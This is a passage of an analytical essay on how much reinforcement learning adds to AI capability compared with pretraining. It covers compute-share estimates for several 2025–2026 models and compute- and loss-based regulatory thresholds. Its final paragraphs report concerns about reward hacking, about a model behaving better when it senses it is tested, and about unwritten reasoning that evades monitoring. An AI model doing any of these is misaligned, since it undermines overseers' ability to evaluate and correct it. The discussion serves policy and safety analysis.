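A rising index can't by itself show what RL contributed in 2026, because pretraining improved at the same time. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any RL, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits OpenAI's published figures and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. This undercuts Ord's premise that pretraining had stalled.

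The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in late 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's and that Anthropic's models had a similar one only in late 2025. He asked whether Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale RL arriving there later, while others credited AI coding assistants. If so, part of the recent progress is Anthropic catching up on a gain OpenAI had already made, which would be easier to reconcile with Ord's view than a new acceleration.

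Older models allow a cleaner comparison. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the index, which runs a few points apart from Epoch's. The Chinese news site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists the values:

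| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, although their pretraining losses are almost equal. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5, which had clearly better pretraining than GPT-4o but no training in long reasoning, scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their capability scores are 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger increase came with 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model.

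So RL can add a great deal to a given pretrained model, in this case more than a substantial improvement in pretraining did. That counts against reading Ord as saying that RL is a minor supplement. But o1 and o3 write far longer answers than GPT-4o, and the index doesn't hold length constant, so the 22-point gain includes the effect of extra inference compute, which Ord thinks accounts for most of the benefit. The gain also comes from the period when RL used little compute relative to pretraining, so it doesn't bear on his argument about how much compute further RL scaling requires once the two are equal.

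The same figures give that argument some support. From o1 to o3, RL compute rose about tenfold and the score rose 6.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, 27 points above o3. At 6.5 points per tenfold increase, RL alone would have had to grow about 16,000 times in 19 months. In Ord's illustration, o3's RL used about 1e24 FLOP, a tenth of the roughly 1e25 FLOP used for pretraining. Multiplying that by 16,000 gives more than 30 times Epoch AI's total for Grok 4. The rate comes from only one pair of models, and better methods may have raised it. Still, most of the gain since o3 probably came from something other than more RL. Kaplan himself attributes the progress of recent years to better algorithms, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 1e26 FLOP in training.

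Kaplan nevertheless expects that developers could gain more from RL if they had to. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed common limits based on pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan objects that such a cap would push companies towards smaller, cheaper pretrained models with very intensive RL on top. He evidently doesn't think returns to RL have run out, though a company that turns to RL because it can't improve its pretraining may get a worse return than it otherwise would.

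## The share of reinforcement learning in later models

Few developers publish how much compute they use for each training stage, so it is hard to tell how far others followed xAI. None of the figures below clearly shows a later model using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Xiaomi's largest 2026 model used about a fifth as much, and an outside estimate for GPT-5 is so wide that it includes equal amounts. xAI has disclosed little since Grok 4. When it announced Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said it had reused Grok 4's RL infrastructure but didn't give a compute figure.

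### GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT to use less training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI took a smaller pretrained model and focused on post-training, which includes RL and fine-tuning on worked examples.

Epoch illustrates the reasoning with round numbers. Suppose GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the newer reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance on top of only $20 million of pretraining. Post-training would rise from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, so a higher RL share can come entirely from a smaller pretraining run.

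The illustration isn't an estimate of OpenAI's budget. In the same article, Epoch guesses that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, well above the illustration's $200 million. Epoch also calls the tenfold saving in pretraining a rough figure, because it is based on limited data and varies between tests.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or kept training the smaller model until its total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute for the first option, and lacked either those or enough good training problems for the second. Larger models are slower to run through training problems, so each experiment takes more time and compute. OpenAI was also under pressure to release soon because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. If Epoch is right, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could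 before the release. xAI presumably faced the same shortages when it ran RL at pretraining scale, so there is reason to doubt that it got full value from the compute.

Epoch AI separately estimated that GPT-5's RL used 10% to 200% as much compute as its pretraining, or 9% to 67% of the two combined. Its median estimate for the combined total was about 5e25 FLOP, at which RL would have used between 4.5e24 and 3.3e25 FLOP. The top of that range is about a quarter of the 1.25e26 FLOP that Grok 4's RL used if Grok 4's two training stages took equal chip time. GPT-5 may therefore have had a larger RL share than Grok 4 while using far less RL compute.

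Epoch expected the shift to smaller models to be short-lived, because post-training compute could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for much more than another year. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### Developers that publish their costs

DeepSeek's December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2 puts the post-training budget at more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that refers to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining, which took 2.66 million H800-hours, post-training took at least 266,000 hours. R1 had taken 147,000, or about 5.5%. DeepSeek would then have at least roughly doubled its post-training compute within a year, though it may still have used far less than for pretraining. The 10% figure is a lower bound and covers all of post-training, so it doesn't show how much compute went to RL.

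The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models with their training data and code, is less exact about chip time. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the training of its 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, which at $2 per H100-hour is about 1.4 million hours. Post-training took around nine days, including several attempts at each stage to find suitable settings, and testing the model along the way used a good deal of the compute. Pretraining still took most of the chip time, so reinforcement learning did not match it for this model, but this is little evidence about companies with a hundred times the budget.

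The most useful account is *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. It describes two models that Xiaomi trained with the stated aim of scaling up RL. The larger, Pro, uses 42 billion parameters per token, and the smaller, Flash, uses 15 billion. RL cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash.

Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. R1-Zero used 512 answers per step. The attempts were also much longer, at roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, because the model worked as an agent, editing code, running programs and reading the results. About two-thirds of the tasks involved coding. Generating the attempts took 43.8% of Pro's RL cost and updating the model took 43.5%. The remaining 12.7% went to a grader, another model that inspects attempts and ranks the successful ones by quality.

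Xiaomi tracked the score on DeepSWE, a test of long software-development tasks, as the cost accumulated. Pro's score rose from 58.4 to 72.6 and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. The gains generally came with more tokens per task, so some of the improvement comes with a higher cost each time someone uses the model, as Ord would predict.

*MiMo-V2.6* reports RL costs but not pretraining costs, so the ratio between them has to be estimated. Pro's pretraining used 30 trillion tokens, or about 7.6e24 FLOP at 6 FLOP per parameter per token. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3e24 FLOP and 2.66 million chip-hours. At the same FLOP per chip-hour and $2 per chip-hour, Pro's pretraining would have cost about $12 million, and RL would be about 21% of that. Flash's pretraining used 48 trillion tokens, or 4.3e24 FLOP, so it would have cost about $7 million, and RL would be 13% of that.

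These ratios could easily be off by a factor of two, since Xiaomi may have used different chips at different prices. They also leave out a training phase between pretraining and RL, and counting that phase as pretraining would lower them. But for Pro's RL to have cost as much as its pretraining, Xiaomi would have needed to pretrain it for a little over a fifth of what DeepSeek spent per FLOP to pretrain V3.

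RL on Pro cost about a fifth as much as pretraining but used at most a few percent as much FLOP. Each RL step processed around 3 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token (2 to generate and 6 to update), a step took about 1.1e21 FLOP. The report plots a timeline of 30 steps. If that was the whole run, it took about 3e22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining. This estimate is probably too low, because it implies that the chips ran at under 1% of an H100's peak, and it leaves out the grader and the extra work of handling very long texts. Ten times as much would still be only 4% of pretraining.

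### Anthropic's totals

Anthropic has disclosed an upper bound on the total training compute of most Claude models released in 2026, but not the share used for RL. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's models had used less than 1e26 FLOP, some of them much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish then clarified that the total includes post-training and RL.

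Most 2026 Claude models used less than 1e26 FLOP in total, so their RL stages also used less than that, whatever RL's share was. That is less than Grok 4's RL stage used on the equal-chip-time reading. Grok 4's total of about 5e26 FLOP is at least five times theirs, so it is a poor guide to how much compute a leading model needs, even if its split between pretraining and RL turns out to be common.

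The word "most" in the statement allows for exceptions. In reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have exceeded 1e26 FLOP without contradicting the statement, and he thought Opus 5.5 probably exceeded it too. He still lowered his estimate for the Opus 4 series. He had guessed that its pretraining took about 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, but now thought the equivalent of 25,000 H100s was more likely.

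Other outside estimates may need the same correction. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, at 1.5e26 FLOP. It marks the figure as speculative and bases it partly on the assumption that a larger model was trained at a larger scale. McCandlish's statement covers only 2026 models, so it doesn't contradict this figure, but it does weaken the case for inferring a model's compute from its rank among competitors. The estimate for Grok 4 has a somewhat better basis, because xAI described the size of its cluster and claimed large increases in compute.

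| Model | Date | Source of the figure | Unit | RL relative to pretraining | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, illustration | August 2025 | Epoch AI | Money | 10%, all post-training | 9% |
| GPT-5, estimated range | August 2025 | Epoch AI | FLOP | 10–200% | 9–67% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Late 2025 | *Olmo 3* | Chip time | Below 100% | Below 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | DeepSeek | Cost | Above 10%, all post-training | |
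| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | Arithmetic from *MiMo-V2.6* | Money | About 21% | About 18% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | Arithmetic from *MiMo-V2.6* | Money | About 13% | About 11% |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | Anthropic | FLOP | | |

The companies in the table that publish their costs do not have the largest budgets. Grok 4's RL would have cost about $245 million at equal chip time, more than 90 times what Xiaomi spent on RL for Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google may have reached parity without disclosing it.

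### Rules that count FLOP

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 1e26 FLOP, as 机器之心 notes.

When the EU drafted its AI law, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and adding more reliably made models more capable. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that the sum of pretraining and post-training compute has become a worse measure of capability. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which was probably built on GPT-4o. The added reasoning training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level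 science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. Longer answers account for part of this, but Epoch argues that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

Xiaomi's Flash and Pro models show the same problem. After RL, Flash scored 65.7 on DeepSWE, well above the 58.4 that Pro scored before RL. Yet Pro had used about 1.75 times as much pretraining compute as Flash, and Flash's RL added little to its total. A regulator who ranked those two versions by FLOP would therefore put them in the wrong order for the kind of work DeepSWE tests. Both models may also fall below the EU's legal threshold. Pro's pretraining and RL together come to roughly 8e24 FLOP, although its intermediate training phase could put it above the threshold if that phase used more than about 8 trillion tokens.

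A regulator could try to correct the compute total by counting each RL operation several times, but no single weight would work for long. Each RL operation improved o1 a great deal because o1 had so little RL. If Ord is right about diminishing returns, the same operation would add much less to a model that already uses as much compute for RL as for pre-training.

The sum also doesn't show how much chip time training took. Two models could each use 9e25 FLOP, one with almost no RL and the other with FLOP split equally between pretraining and RL. If RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilisation, the second model would need about twice as much chip time as the first, though both are below the American threshold.

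Epoch points out that current rules don't count the compute used by models that supply rewards during RL. For Pro, the grader accounted for about an eighth of the RL cost. Using one model to write training text for another can take more compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pretraining. The EU's rules count that compute, but President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did not.

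Epoch still sees a use for compute thresholds. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, auditors can check the figure afterwards, and it can be compared between companies. Epoch suggests using compute to pick out models for closer examination and combining it with tests of what those models can do, or regulating companies and applications as well as individual models.

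McCandlish also wants a lower threshold. Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold of 1e26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 1e25 for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, though he says he can't see their figures. The lower threshold would cover more models that get much of their ability from RL, but total training compute would still be a poor way to rank them.

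### Limits on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms that FLOP counts don't capture, and a developer can measure it before the RL stage begins.

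For the same reason, a limit on pretraining loss can't account for anything RL adds. On the figures Kaplan compared, such a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) report in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining among the difficulties. They think such a limit would do some good, but they prefer other proposals and would use it alongside further measures.

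Kaplan worries more about the push towards heavier RL. According to 机器之心's account of his argument, developers might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Relabelling part of pretraining this way would raise the RL share and make comparisons with Grok 4 mostly meaningless.

He also thinks this kind of training could be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers intended. As evidence for the value of strong pretraining, he cites an automated audit of four models post-trained in the same period. Their misbehaviour scores (lower is better) fall from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest.

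Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. He also accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. The four models were chosen to differ in their pretraining, not in how much RL they received, so the comparison is weak evidence that heavier RL would make a given model more dangerous.
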